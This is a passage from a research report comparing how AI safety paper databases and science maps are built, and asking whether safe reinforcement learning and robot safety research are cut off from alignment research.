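Corm, a LessWrong contributor, used citations to build a database of AI safety papers published since 2020. Corm wanted to condense each paper so that an AI working on a particular problem could scan all the summaries and choose what to read. Corm first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. The database held nearly 4,000 papers when Corm announced it in 2026.

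Corm's account of the method includes no special rule for reinforcement learning, so a safe RL paper has to pass the citation threshold and then Claude's judgement. The test paper cites only one alignment paper, so it fails the threshold. The one uncertainty is whether the starting list included several safe RL papers, because the test paper might then cite enough of them to pass.

This rule would badly distort any measurement of cross-citation, because it selects papers by the citations being measured. Suppose there are 2,000 safe RL papers, and 100 of them cite three or more papers from the starting list. If the list contains no safe RL papers, at most those 100 can enter the database. Anyone who used it to estimate the share of safe RL papers that cite that much alignment research would get 100%, when the true figure is 5%. Corm built the database for finding papers, and it may serve that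 purpose well.

Corm acknowledged that the method favours work close to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts, and later reported finishing a first pass at adding forum posts.

### Fixed conferences and chosen laboratories

Many researchers begin with a list of conferences instead. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from their twelve conferences, none of them on robotics. The list alone therefore excludes the test paper.

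If the lab had published at NeurIPS, one of the twelve, its paper would have needed to match at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The safety keywords include "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift", three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. They do not include "safe exploration", "side effects", "safe reinforcement learning" or any term for constraints. The paper might still have matched a general term such as "autonomous systems" or "validation". Roytburg and Miller then asked a language model whether AI safety or AI ethics was the main topic, and told it to reject papers that merely applied AI to another domain, so it could have accepted or rejected a paper about a robot arm.

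Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 known safety papers and matched 90.67% of them. But they had sampled those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. If the surveys covered little safe RL, the test papers would too, and the keywords could miss safe RL papers elsewhere and still score well on the test.

Keywords can also determine which side of a gap a paper falls on. "Interpretability" counts towards safety and "transparency" towards ethics, although Roytburg and Miller say that research under both names deals with the opacity of models.

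Silva covered many of the same conferences with a narrower definition of safety. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a separate class called reliability. Silva's ethics labels agreed closely with Roytburg and Miller's, but their safety group also included robustness and explainability. A safe RL paper from NeurIPS would probably count as reliability or general machine learning, neither of which Silva analysed in detail. The test paper would be excluded anyway, because none of Silva's ten conferences is a robotics conference.

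Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that there are no peer-reviewed conferences devoted only to AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. For safety, they used 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers. They excluded papers on specific applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids, and this category might well include robot arms.

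However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of laboratories includes the Safe Robotics Lab. If the test paper had come from that lab, they would at least have considered it. The same paper from another robotics lab could have entered only through the earlier review or the list of individual researchers. As with AugMix, the authors' workplace could therefore matter as much as the paper's content.

### The main corpora side by side

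For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students picked 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon. They followed social media, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and checked their choices against four expert reading lists. A canon chosen this way probably includes safe RL papers only if alignment researchers already read them.

In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the published rule, and "not excluded" means the rule does not restrict where a paper appeared.

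| Corpus | Admission rule | Size | Years | Safe RL in? | Robotics venues in? | Forum writing in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Motivated by the safety of transformative AI | About 930 | Mainly 2016–2020 | Probably little | Not excluded | Some |
| ETO | Classifier trained on a broad definition | About 45,000 | 2018–2023 | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Corm | Cites three of about 350 starting papers; Claude confirms | Nearly 4,000 | From 2020 | Only if it cites them | Not excluded | Added later |
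| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences; keywords, then a language model | 6,442 | 2020–2025 | Only through general keywords | No | No |
| Silva | Ten conferences; language model | 6,408 | 2020–2025 | Probably not | No | No |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Safety: earlier review and chosen laboratories; ethics: two conferences | 3,550 | Up to July 2025 | Probably some | Not excluded | No |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Canon picked by hand | 200 | 2015–2025 | Probably little | Not excluded | Used to find papers |

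ETO's corpus is the only one in the table that certainly covers robotics venues widely, and it probably has no forum posts. The corpora that include forum posts grew out of alignment research and include robotics papers only if they meet an alignment-based rule. None of these corpora has enough of both literatures to count citations fairly in each direction.

CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* starts from a map of science as a whole and looks for clusters related to safety, so it does not fit the table. Research can appear on such a map even if nobody has labelled it AI safety.

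### Narrow rules and broad ones

The reasons for a narrow rule are mostly practical. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors assess safety organisations, and a donor who cares about TAI learns little from thousands of papers that robotics labs would have written anyway. The database was also a side project, and Riedel said there were far too many papers merely relevant to safety for the two of them to process.

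Silva chose a narrow definition for a different reason. AI companies use a similar one in the frameworks that determine which risks require them to act. Silva wanted to know what research falls inside it, so a broader definition would have been a mistake.

Both are good reasons, but neither applies to a study of how far safe RL is from alignment. A narrow rule for choosing papers can also bias the answer in either direction. Riedel and Deibel's rule makes alignment look more isolated than it is, and Corm's makes safe RL look closer to alignment than it is.

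ETO chose a broad definition of AI safety to cover many plausible views of what it is. This avoids assuming from the start that robot safety and alignment are different subjects, but it also makes alignment a very small part of the total. Riedel and Deibel's core set of 360 works would make up less than 1% of ETO's 45,000 articles, although the two cover different years. Trends in ETO's total therefore mostly reflect robustness, bias and other large topics. A gap between safe RL and alignment also can't appear as long as they share one label, however rarely their papers cite each other.

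A broad collection is still the better place to start measuring the gap, because researchers can divide it into safe RL, robotics and alignment afterwards, try several definitions of each, and see whether the result changes. They cannot test a definition that covers papers they never collected. But they would need to add forum posts to a collection like ETO's.

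## Where citation maps place reward learning, robotics and AI risk

Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET searched a map of all science for clusters of safety research and published the results in February 2022. Their record of which topics shared a cluster is indirect evidence of how separate alignment is from safe RL and robotics.

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe how CSET built the map. They merged four large publication databases, connected about 55 million papers by their citations, and used an algorithm to divide the network into clusters averaging several hundred papers. They dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moved its papers to the clusters they shared the most citations with. This left about 127,000 clusters, and most papers belong to only one.

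### The search for safety clusters

Toner and Acharya looked for three kinds of research: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning. They drew up a list of search terms from three overviews of AI safety. The terms for reward learning included "inverse reinforcement learning", "imitation learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility". The list also had three general terms, including "AI alignment". Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning.

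They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a search term and at least half were AI papers. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and discarded the clusters that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction or health records, which left 13. They judged a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster, large enough for a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

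The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in all clusters made up mostly of AI research. Robustness accounted for 6,154 papers, most of them about inputs designed to make a system fail. Interpretability accounted for 5,004 and reward learning for 4,039.

### Reward learning among the robots

Toner and Acharya judged that all three reward-learning clusters clearly belonged to human-robot interaction. They thought this made sense because reward learning mostly involves reinforcement learning, which people had used most in robotics. The table lists these clusters and two others that bear on the same question. "Relevant" means relevant to the kind of safety research under which Toner and Acharya considered each cluster.

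| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant (main text) | Relevant (appendix) | Among the eight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 68% | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% | 56% | Yes |
| People training robots by teaching and giving feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% | Yes |
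| Human-robot interaction, including robot movements that people can read | 539 | Not given | 16% | No |
| AI risk and the future of AI | 1,268 | Not given | 41% | No |

The most cited work in the three clusters is a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. Another of the most cited is an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, or learning rewards from observed behaviour, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot later became a standard illustration in alignment research.

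These clusters do not show that alignment was already part of robotics. Toner and Acharya thought that much of the work in them had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They knew of reward-learning researchers who worried about badly specified goals but did not count them. They also called reward learning a more awkward fit with AI safety than robustness or interpretability, and hesitated over whether to include learning from demonstrations, which made up most of the largest cluster. In papers on learning from demonstrations, the robot often just copies a movement, and the researchers aren't trying to give it a fuller understanding of what people want.

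The relevance percentages don't measure researchers' motivation either. Toner and Acharya counted a paper as relevant if its system learned or inferred a reward, especially from a person, regardless of why the system was built. A paper by an engineer who just wanted a robot arm to fold towels could therefore count toward the 68%.

The study's main text and appendix give different figures for two of the clusters, with no explanation. The gap for inverse reinforcement learning, 81% against 56%, is hard to explain by the stated margin of error. Across all three clusters, the main text implies about 2,900 relevant papers (72% of the total) and the appendix about 2,550 (63%). Every figure is above the 40% cut-off, so either set would have led to the same choice of clusters. But the share of this literature that is about reward learning is better cited as a range than as a single percentage.

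Toner and Acharya dropped the cluster that included work on readable robot movements. They had considered it under interpretability, since a person who can tell what a robot will do next understands it better in some sense, but they judged only 16% of its papers relevant. One part of human-robot interaction therefore counted as AI safety research and another did not because of how they defined interpretability, not because of any difference in whom the two groups cited.

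Even the clusters they kept cover only a small part of robotics. CSET's *Concentrations of AI-Related Topics in Research* counted 477 robotics clusters on the same version of the map in July 2021, using a threshold of 25% for both robotics papers and AI papers. The cluster with the highest share of robotics papers was largely about humanoid robots, including how they push heavy loads. Reward learning may have been close to alignment, but these three clusters are not evidence that the few hundred other robotics clusters were also close to it.

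### The cluster with *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems* was in none of the eight clusters, but it was the second most cited work among papers in the AI risk cluster. The most cited was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Third and fourth were *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Toner and Acharya suspected that many papers cited Moravec only for his remark that perception and movement are harder for computers than abstract thought.

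This cluster was not on the list because fewer than half its papers were AI papers. Toner and Acharya described it in an appendix anyway because it was obviously about AI safety. It contained philosophy, futurism, studies of public opinion and a small amount of technical safety research.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known list of technical safety problems, was in a cluster with work by Kurzweil and Bostrom. This is striking because Amodei and colleagues had placed their paper between the engineers and the futurists. The study's most suggestive evidence of separation is that this paper was in a different cluster from the research on robots that learn what people want, which was spread across three others.

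However, a paper's cluster is a poor guide to its position if many fields cite it. Suppose such a paper has 1,000 citation links, of which 300 go to papers on AI risk, 200 to reinforcement learning, 150 to robotics, and the rest to dozens of other clusters. The algorithm would probably put it in the AI risk cluster, even though 70% of its links go elsewhere. On the map it would then look like an ordinary AI risk paper rather than one that connects several fields.

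Chance may also have played a part. According to ETO, which now maintains the map, different runs of the clustering algorithm often put the same paper in different clusters unless ETO first removes unstable papers and links. CSET switched to a more stable method in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters. They list the new cluster that most closely matches the old AI-risk cluster as a whole, but do not report whether it still includes *Concrete Problems*.

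### The missing safe RL cluster

Toner and Acharya define robustness in their appendix as ensuring that AI systems stay within safe limits whatever conditions they meet. That definition would also fit safe RL quite well, and "safe exploration" was one of the search terms. Yet they describe none of the 13 shortlisted clusters as being about safe RL or control. The topic can form a group on other kinds of map. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which mapped words that appear together, found a group on the safe control of agents under constraints.

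Safe RL probably wasn't too small to have a cluster, because a cluster needed only 50 papers and the field had its own survey by 2015. But even a large number of papers may not form a cluster if they mostly cite work outside safe RL.

The search terms are a more plausible explanation. In a cluster of 500 papers, at least 25 had to contain one of the terms. The list included "safe exploration", which describes only part of safe RL, but not "safe reinforcement learning", "constrained" or anything specific to control theory. The hypothetical paper from the previous section, about a robot arm that limits the force of its touch, could describe all its results without using any term on the list.

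A second CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), used much broader terms. It searched for 13 qualities that the US standards agency NIST associates with trustworthy AI, including safety, reliability, robustness and fairness, and found 322,209 AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, or 14% of all AI papers. In 18 clusters, at least a quarter of the papers were among these.

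None of the 18 clusters is about safe RL, constraints or control. A cluster made up mainly of safe RL papers should easily have been included, because most such papers presumably have "safe" or "safety" in the title or abstract. Six of the clusters concern attacks on AI systems, and others deal with privacy, fairness, gender bias in language models, or uncertainty in neural networks. Reinforcement learning appears only in a cluster on explaining an agent's decisions to people, and robotics only in a cluster on protecting industrial robots and their software from attackers.

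Toney and Probasco's list also has no cluster on reward learning or AI risk. Toner and Acharya give the closest match on the newer map for each of their eight clusters. Based on these matches, all three robustness clusters and the larger interpretability cluster reappear in the later study. The reward-learning clusters probably dropped out because fewer of their papers use words such as "robustness" or "trust". Some matches are loose. The closest match for the cluster on explaining an agent's decisions is one that Toner and Acharya had rejected as incoherent, with papers on negotiation and English classes.

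Having too few search terms therefore cannot fully explain the missing safe RL cluster. The way CSET identifies AI papers may also contribute. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes a classifier trained on papers whose authors had filed them under artificial intelligence, machine learning or multi-agent systems. That list excludes control theory and robotics, which has a separate label. Rahkovsky and colleagues also treated English-language papers from before 2010 as non-AI, which would lower the AI share of any cluster with a long history.

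Both searches depended on that label. Toner and Acharya required at least half of a cluster's papers to be AI papers, and very few engineering clusters reach that threshold. In CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science*, computer science accounts for 95% of the clusters in which between 50% and 75% of papers are about AI. Toney and Probasco set no threshold for clusters, but they counted a paper only if it was an AI paper and contained one of their terms. Both searches could therefore miss a cluster on control barrier functions even if every abstract in it contained the word "safety".

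Robot safety may have disappeared in the same way. CSET's count of robotics clusters includes one with 1,384 papers on developing and testing automated vehicles. One of its five core papers, those with the strongest citation links inside the cluster, is a survey of how to assess the vehicles' safety. Neither study includes such a cluster.

I expect the label to matter less for safe RL, which appears at machine-learning conferences as well as robotics ones. The most likely explanation is that its papers were grouped into other clusters.

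Toner and Acharya raise the possibility that reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning (RL) sit in a cluster about deep RL in general. Rahkovsky and colleagues' list of fast-growing clusters includes one on actor-critic models, a common family of RL algorithms, and one on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that learning robots can use to estimate their uncertainty. Safe RL papers could plausibly belong to either.

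Something similar happens in biology. In *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) found that clusters of 2.9 million biomedical papers matched diseases and organisms well but scientific disciplines badly. Papers on invasive biology, for example, ended up in clusters about particular species instead of forming their own. A safe RL paper may likewise share more citations with papers about its algorithm or its robot than with other papers about safety. Toney and Probasco's counts fit this explanation. AI papers with "safe" or "safety" in the title or abstract appeared in 9,120 different clusters, compared with 958 for "fairness".

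Looking up the clusters of a few dozen well-known safe RL papers would be a direct check. If the papers were scattered across clusters, safe RL would have no single position on the map from which to measure its distance to alignment.

### Citations across cluster boundaries

Papers in different clusters can still cite one another often. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested their map on 1.6 million review articles, which they identified as papers with 100 to 1,000 references. On average, only 24.3% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. The share may be higher for ordinary papers, since reviews cover more ground than most.

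Published cluster lists don't show how often a paper cites work in other clusters. A hypothetical reward-learning paper might have 40 references, with 12 in its own cluster, six in the AI-risk cluster and 22 scattered over many others. It would probably stay in the reward-learning cluster, although 15% of its references are to AI-risk papers. The lists would not distinguish it from a paper in the same cluster that cites nothing on AI risk.

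CSET does calculate how strongly clusters are connected, because it needs this to draw the map. For clusters A and B, Rahkovsky and colleagues use the formula:

$$\text{strength}(A,B)=\frac{\text{citation links between }A\text{ and }B}{\text{links between }A\text{ and all other clusters}}$$

If the AI-risk cluster had 5,000 links to other clusters and 100 of them went to a reward-learning cluster, the strength would be 2%. If the reward-learning cluster had 20,000 outside links, the same 100 would give a strength of only 0.5% when measured from the reward-learning cluster. Neither figure shows which cluster's papers cite the other's, because the formula ignores the direction of each citation. The formula also doesn't compare the number of links with the number expected by chance.

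Toner and Acharya published no such figure for any pair of their clusters. Toney and Probasco came closer, with a chart linking any two of their 18 clusters that had more than four citations between them in a year. But the chart gives no rates and omits the clusters relevant here.

The different clusters therefore show only that, in 2021, reward learning had stronger citation ties to robotics than to general writing on AI risk, while *Concrete Problems* had its strongest ties to that general writing. How often the two groups cited each other is unknown. The study also predates the widespread use of human feedback to train chatbots, which gave reward learning a major application outside robotics.

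### The map since December 2025

Repeating the 2022 search today would not give a clean comparison, because the clustering method has changed. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* announced a method that groups papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. Under the old method, a single citation sometimes put papers on unrelated subjects in the same cluster. The new clusters do not correspond one to one with the old ones, so readers can no longer use the cluster numbers that Toner and Acharya published to find the same clusters in the current map.

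Similar wording can now bring papers together on the map, which makes the map better for finding research on a topic but worse for judging whether two groups read each other.

ETO's *Map of Science*, updated in October 2026, has more than 91,000 clusters. Users can filter them for AI safety, but the filter is too loose to reveal a gap between these fields because it includes any cluster in which at least 10% of the articles from the past five years carry ETO's broad safety label.

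ETO's own selections from the older, citation-only map don't help either. *The state of global AI safety research* picked out clusters on data poisoning, fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Red-hot topics in AI research* named gender bias, attacks on face recognition and leaks of training data. Neither mentions safe RL or robots that learn from people, but both searches favoured large or fast-growing clusters, so they could easily have missed one that was neither.

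Since July 2026, researchers have been able to download ETO's cluster data, including a summary and a list of leading papers for each cluster. They could use it to check whether prominent safe RL, robotics and alignment papers now share clusters. The listed fields don't include the strength of connections between clusters, although ETO calculates it for the map. Each release also covers a single point in time, so it can't show how a field has changed. Researchers who want a cross-citation rate or a trend since 2020 still have to count references in the papers themselves.

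## What text and topic maps show

CSET built its map from publication databases, which hold very little forum writing. A map based on wording can include forum posts as well as papers. Researchers have made several such maps, some starting from alignment reading lists and others from searches for safe RL or for robots in the workplace. These subjects are closer together on some maps than on others.

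### Robotics researchers on a map of alignment

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. They wanted to help newcomers navigate a field whose researchers share ideas through forums, preprints, talks and semi-public notes.

Kirchner and colleagues converted each document into an embedding of 768 numbers with SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers. SPECTER's developers trained it on citations, so two papers tend to get similar embeddings if one cites the other. The model's input is a title and an abstract. Many forum posts have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

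To draw the map, they reduced the 768 dimensions to two with UMAP, a method designed to keep each document near its closest neighbours. They set the number of neighbours to 250. Other settings gave similar maps, but the maps became unstable with fewer than 40 neighbours.

They found groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides documents into k groups, each with its own centre. It looks for the centres that minimise the total squared distance from every document to the nearest one:

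$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k}\ \sum_i\ \min_j\ \lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here xᵢ is the embedding of document i, and μⱼ is the centre of group j. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each document to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its documents and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

The researcher has to choose k, the number of groups. Adding a group can always reduce the total distance, so researchers usually stop when another group would reduce it only slightly. Kirchner and colleagues chose five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

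As with γ in citation clustering, the choice of k can decide whether two subjects look separate. Suppose alignment theory sits at 0 on a line, reward learning at 6 and safe RL at 8. With k set to two, the algorithm groups reward learning with safe RL because both are far from theory. It separates them if k is three, or if k is two and the researcher leaves out the theory papers, even though the distance between them is still 2.

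The table shows the five groups, with the number of documents by each author in brackets.

| Group | Documents | Most frequent authors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29), Russell (23) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94), Wentworth (57) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14), Christiano (13) |
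| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11), Clark (10) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29), Ngo and Shah (25 each) |

The groups add up to 3,201 documents, about 350 more than the stated number of posts and papers, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The researchers labeled each group after seeing which authors dominated it, then checked the labels against the most common words. "Agent alignment" covers systems that act in an environment, usually trained with reinforcement learning. "Tool alignment" covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. "Alignment foundations" covers basic concepts, and "value alignment" covers working out what people prefer.

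The four leading authors in agent alignment are well known in robotics and reinforcement learning. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel study how robots learn, Anca Dragan studies how they interact with people, and Stuart Russell co-wrote an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning that robotics researchers still cite. The embeddings did not include authors' names, so these four are in the same group because of what they wrote. They wrote at most 141 of the group's 567 documents, or fewer if they co-wrote any. All four were professors at the University of California, Berkeley, so the group may partly reflect one university's unusual mix of interests.

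### How the robotics papers got in

Robot-learning researchers lead a group on Kirchner and colleagues' map of alignment research. This does not show that the two fields had already merged, because Kirchner and colleagues did not search the robotics literature. They started with Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers from two other alignment bibliographies, papers mentioned in an alignment newsletter, and papers they had found themselves. They then removed anything they judged not to be about alignment.

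A robotics paper could therefore enter only if somebody interested in alignment had noticed it. Riedel and Deibel admitted work only if concern about transformative AI had directly motivated it, which is hard to believe of 55 papers by Levine. Many of them more likely came through the newsletter, which also covered work from outside alignment. The forum contributor who was puzzled by the word "safe" had found a safe RL paper the same way. Kirchner and colleagues do not report how each paper entered, so this is a guess.

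The agent alignment group is therefore good evidence that people in alignment were following some research on robots and reinforcement learning by 2022. It doesn't show how many robotics researchers were following alignment, because the map leaves out robotics papers that nobody in alignment had picked.

### A gap inside alignment

The clearest division on the map is between theory and applied work. Alignment foundations, the largest group, lies mostly apart from both applied groups. Papers on agent and tool alignment appeared mostly on arXiv, while work in the other groups appeared mostly on the forum.

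Value alignment is a more surprising case. Like reward learning, it is about how to learn what people want, yet k-means put most of the writing by Dragan and Russell in one group and much of the forum's discussion of human preferences in another. The separation this report examines may therefore also exist within the alignment literature, between forum writers and the robotics researchers they read.

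Writing style could explain some of this distance. Forum posts often open informally, while an abstract summarizes a whole paper in a few sentences, and SPECTER was trained on scientific papers. A post and a paper with the same idea might therefore get quite different embeddings. However, Kirchner and colleagues describe a smooth transition between the two sources on their map, which would be unlikely if style alone determined the positions.

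They also tested how easily a simple classifier could tell alignment papers from the research they build on. They collected 1,679 other papers that the 707 alignment papers cited, then trained the classifier on the embeddings of 80% of the papers in both sets and tested it on the rest.

The classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. If we pick one alignment paper and one cited paper at random, the classifier gives the alignment paper the higher score 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues considered this good performance, and it was good for their purpose, which was to find new alignment papers automatically. As a measure of separation it is fairly low, because the classifier gives the cited paper the higher score in one pair out of four.

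SPECTER makes the two sets harder to tell apart, because it is trained to place papers close to the ones they cite. The cited papers also come from many areas of AI, so an AUC of 0.75 could hide a sharp boundary with robotics and a blurred one with language modelling. The dataset is public, so someone could repeat the test using only the cited papers on robotics and safe RL.

Kirchner and colleagues then applied the classifier to arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. This is more than six times the original number of papers, and with such a classifier many of them are probably not about alignment. The additions filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment, so part of that gap came from which papers the first collection happened to contain. Robotics has its own section on arXiv, so even the larger collection would miss robotics papers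 that were not also listed under AI.

### Safe RL in peer-reviewed research

*AI Safety for Everyone* drew its papers from academic databases rather than from reading lists. Its two reviewers searched for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". By the time they finished the search on 1 November 2023, they had found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citation links from 11 influential papers.

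The reviewers kept 383 papers. They dropped papers that did not cite a clear need for safe AI as motivation and papers whose results applied only to one narrow use.

They then mapped the terms that occurred in at least ten titles or abstracts, and found four groups:

- Safe RL, with terms for control, constraints, stability and uncertain environments.
- Supervised learning, mostly classification, with terms for noise, accuracy and generalisation.
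- Adversarial attacks on neural networks and defences against them.
- The human and social side of AI, including trust, accountability and health.

Alignment does not form a group on the map. One reason may be that its terms are too rare to appear there. For example, "corrigibility" (the property of an AI system that does not resist correction or shutdown) would have had to occur in the titles or abstracts of at least ten of the 383 papers to be included.

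The reviewers also sorted the papers by which of eight types of risk they addressed. The most common was noise and outliers in data. Unsafe exploration, the central risk in safe RL, ranked fifth. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers corrigibility, agents that tamper with their own reward, and the existential risk from superintelligent machines.

The rarest type covers only part of alignment research. The reviewers put the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences under a different type, "lack of control enforcement", which was the fourth most common. Their two examples of influential papers of this type are a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning a task's reward from demonstrations, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. The type therefore includes both a method from robotics and a method for chatbots. Researchers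 also often discuss corrigibility on forums, which the review did not cover.

Sorting the papers by method brings the fields even closer together. One category, "agent simulations", includes constrained Markov decision processes, safe exploration, reward learning and human oversight. According to *AI Safety for Everyone*, earlier papers in this category dealt mainly with technical problems in reinforcement learning, while more recent ones explicitly try to match a machine's reward to human goals. The reviewers give no count for this shift. They also created the category themselves, so it shows that two informed readers saw the topics as similar, not that the researchers use each other's work.

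Tests on physical robots were relatively rare. One example is a 2022 paper on reinforcement learning for robots that must touch objects safely. It resembles the hypothetical paper about a robot arm, so a database search can find such papers even if no alignment researcher has recommended them.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a simpler search, taking 608 Scopus documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. "Reinforcement learning" was the third most frequent keyword, appearing in 66 documents, behind "AI safety" and "artificial intelligence". This suggests that reinforcement learning is a common topic in research labelled AI safety, though the search would miss safe RL papers that use neither phrase. The study calls for some caution because it gives total citations as 3,971 in one place and 6,071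 in another.

Roman Yampolskiy, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, comes first in its list of authors, with 25 publications. None of the 19 authors listed is among the 21 whom Kirchner and colleagues name as the most frequent in their five groups, even though the two maps sound as if they cover the same field.

### Alignment topics in safe RL papers

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides a check from the other direction, since its map starts from safe RL. The team searched six databases for papers from January 2017 to August 2022 that mentioned safe RL by name or combined reinforcement learning with risk sensitivity or risk management. The search found 418 papers. After screening, 72 remained, each of which proposed or extended a method and tested it in at least one experiment. The team sorted the papers by hand.

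Judging by their titles, only about four of the 72 papers are on topics that an alignment researcher would recognise as part of their field. Two are about letting a person intervene to stop an agent from doing something dangerous, and the alignment researcher Owain Evans co-wrote one of these. A third is about agents that learn from human preferences. The fourth is about agents with a low impact on their surroundings, and has "AI safety" in its title.

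Abbeel, one of the leading authors on the alignment map, also co-wrote a 2020 paper in this collection. The paper adjusts λ, the penalty weight for breaking a constraint, with a kind of controller that engineers have long used in machines. This subject is central to safe RL, and the paper's title contains nothing specific to alignment. An author can therefore appear on both maps without either field's ideas entering the other. Levine, Dragan and Russell wrote none of the 72 papers.

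Titles can hide common ground, however, because safe RL researchers have their own names for some alignment problems. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use the term "reward farming" when an agent ignores its task and exploits a design flaw to collect endless reward, which *Concrete Problems* calls reward hacking. They also use "pollution" for lasting changes that an agent makes to its environment, such as broken glass from dropped bottles. This is very close to the negative side effects in *Concrete Problems*, such as a knocked-over vase.

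The team cites *Concrete Problems* only once, to support a remark that risky behaviour in tasks such as managing investments can lose money, and not for either of these ideas. A citation count would include this as a link to alignment, but a term map would show no link in the passage on reward farming, even though it describes a problem the two fields share.

There is also a real difference in subject. The team identified 178 risks in the 72 papers and recorded what each mainly affected:

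| Main target of the risk | Risks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, including its progress on the task | 148 | 83% |
| The environment | 20 | 11% |
| People, other robots or other agents | 10 | 6% |

Typical risks were falling into a hole, crashing or breaking a constraint. Pollution accounted for only six of the 178. Alignment researchers worry mostly about what a capable agent might do to everyone else. The table probably understates attention to people, since each risk has only one main target even though a car crash, for example, can harm both the agent and its passengers. The difference is still large, and better vocabulary would not remove it.

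Safe RL looks much closer to robotics. Robot control was the most common type of experiment, accounting for 62 of the 168 experiments and appearing in 22 papers. But many of these experiments used standard simulators, so the researchers may have had little contact with people who build robots or study how workers behave around them.

### Robots in the workplace

*Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health* (Liang and Cheng, 2023) maps 137 publications from 2012 to 2022. Liang and Cheng, who work at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched for terms for occupational safety combined with terms for robots, drones and exoskeletons (frames that support a worker's body), then screened the results.

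A map of the 39 author keywords that occurred at least twice shows four groups: the safety of industrial robots, exoskeletons and muscle or joint injuries, human-robot collaboration, and monitoring. "AI" occurs six times and "machine learning" five times. The list includes "low back pain" and "oxygen consumption" but not reinforcement learning, reward, preferences, values or alignment.

The authors most often cited together in these publications were mostly exoskeleton researchers. Liang and Cheng name none of the leading authors from the alignment map. Judging by keywords and authors, this part of robot safety shares almost nothing with alignment and very little with safe RL.

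A later map covers collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people without a safety cage. *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 532 journal articles published through 2022 into six topics: deployment, safety, the division of tasks, interaction, the performance of motors and other moving parts, and programming. Safety here mainly means preventing a robot from hitting a worker, or limiting the injury if it does.

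One standard method in robot safety, called speed and separation monitoring, slows the robot down as a person comes closer. A control barrier function can similarly slow a robot as it approaches a wall, but a map based on keywords would not connect the two methods unless a paper used both terms.

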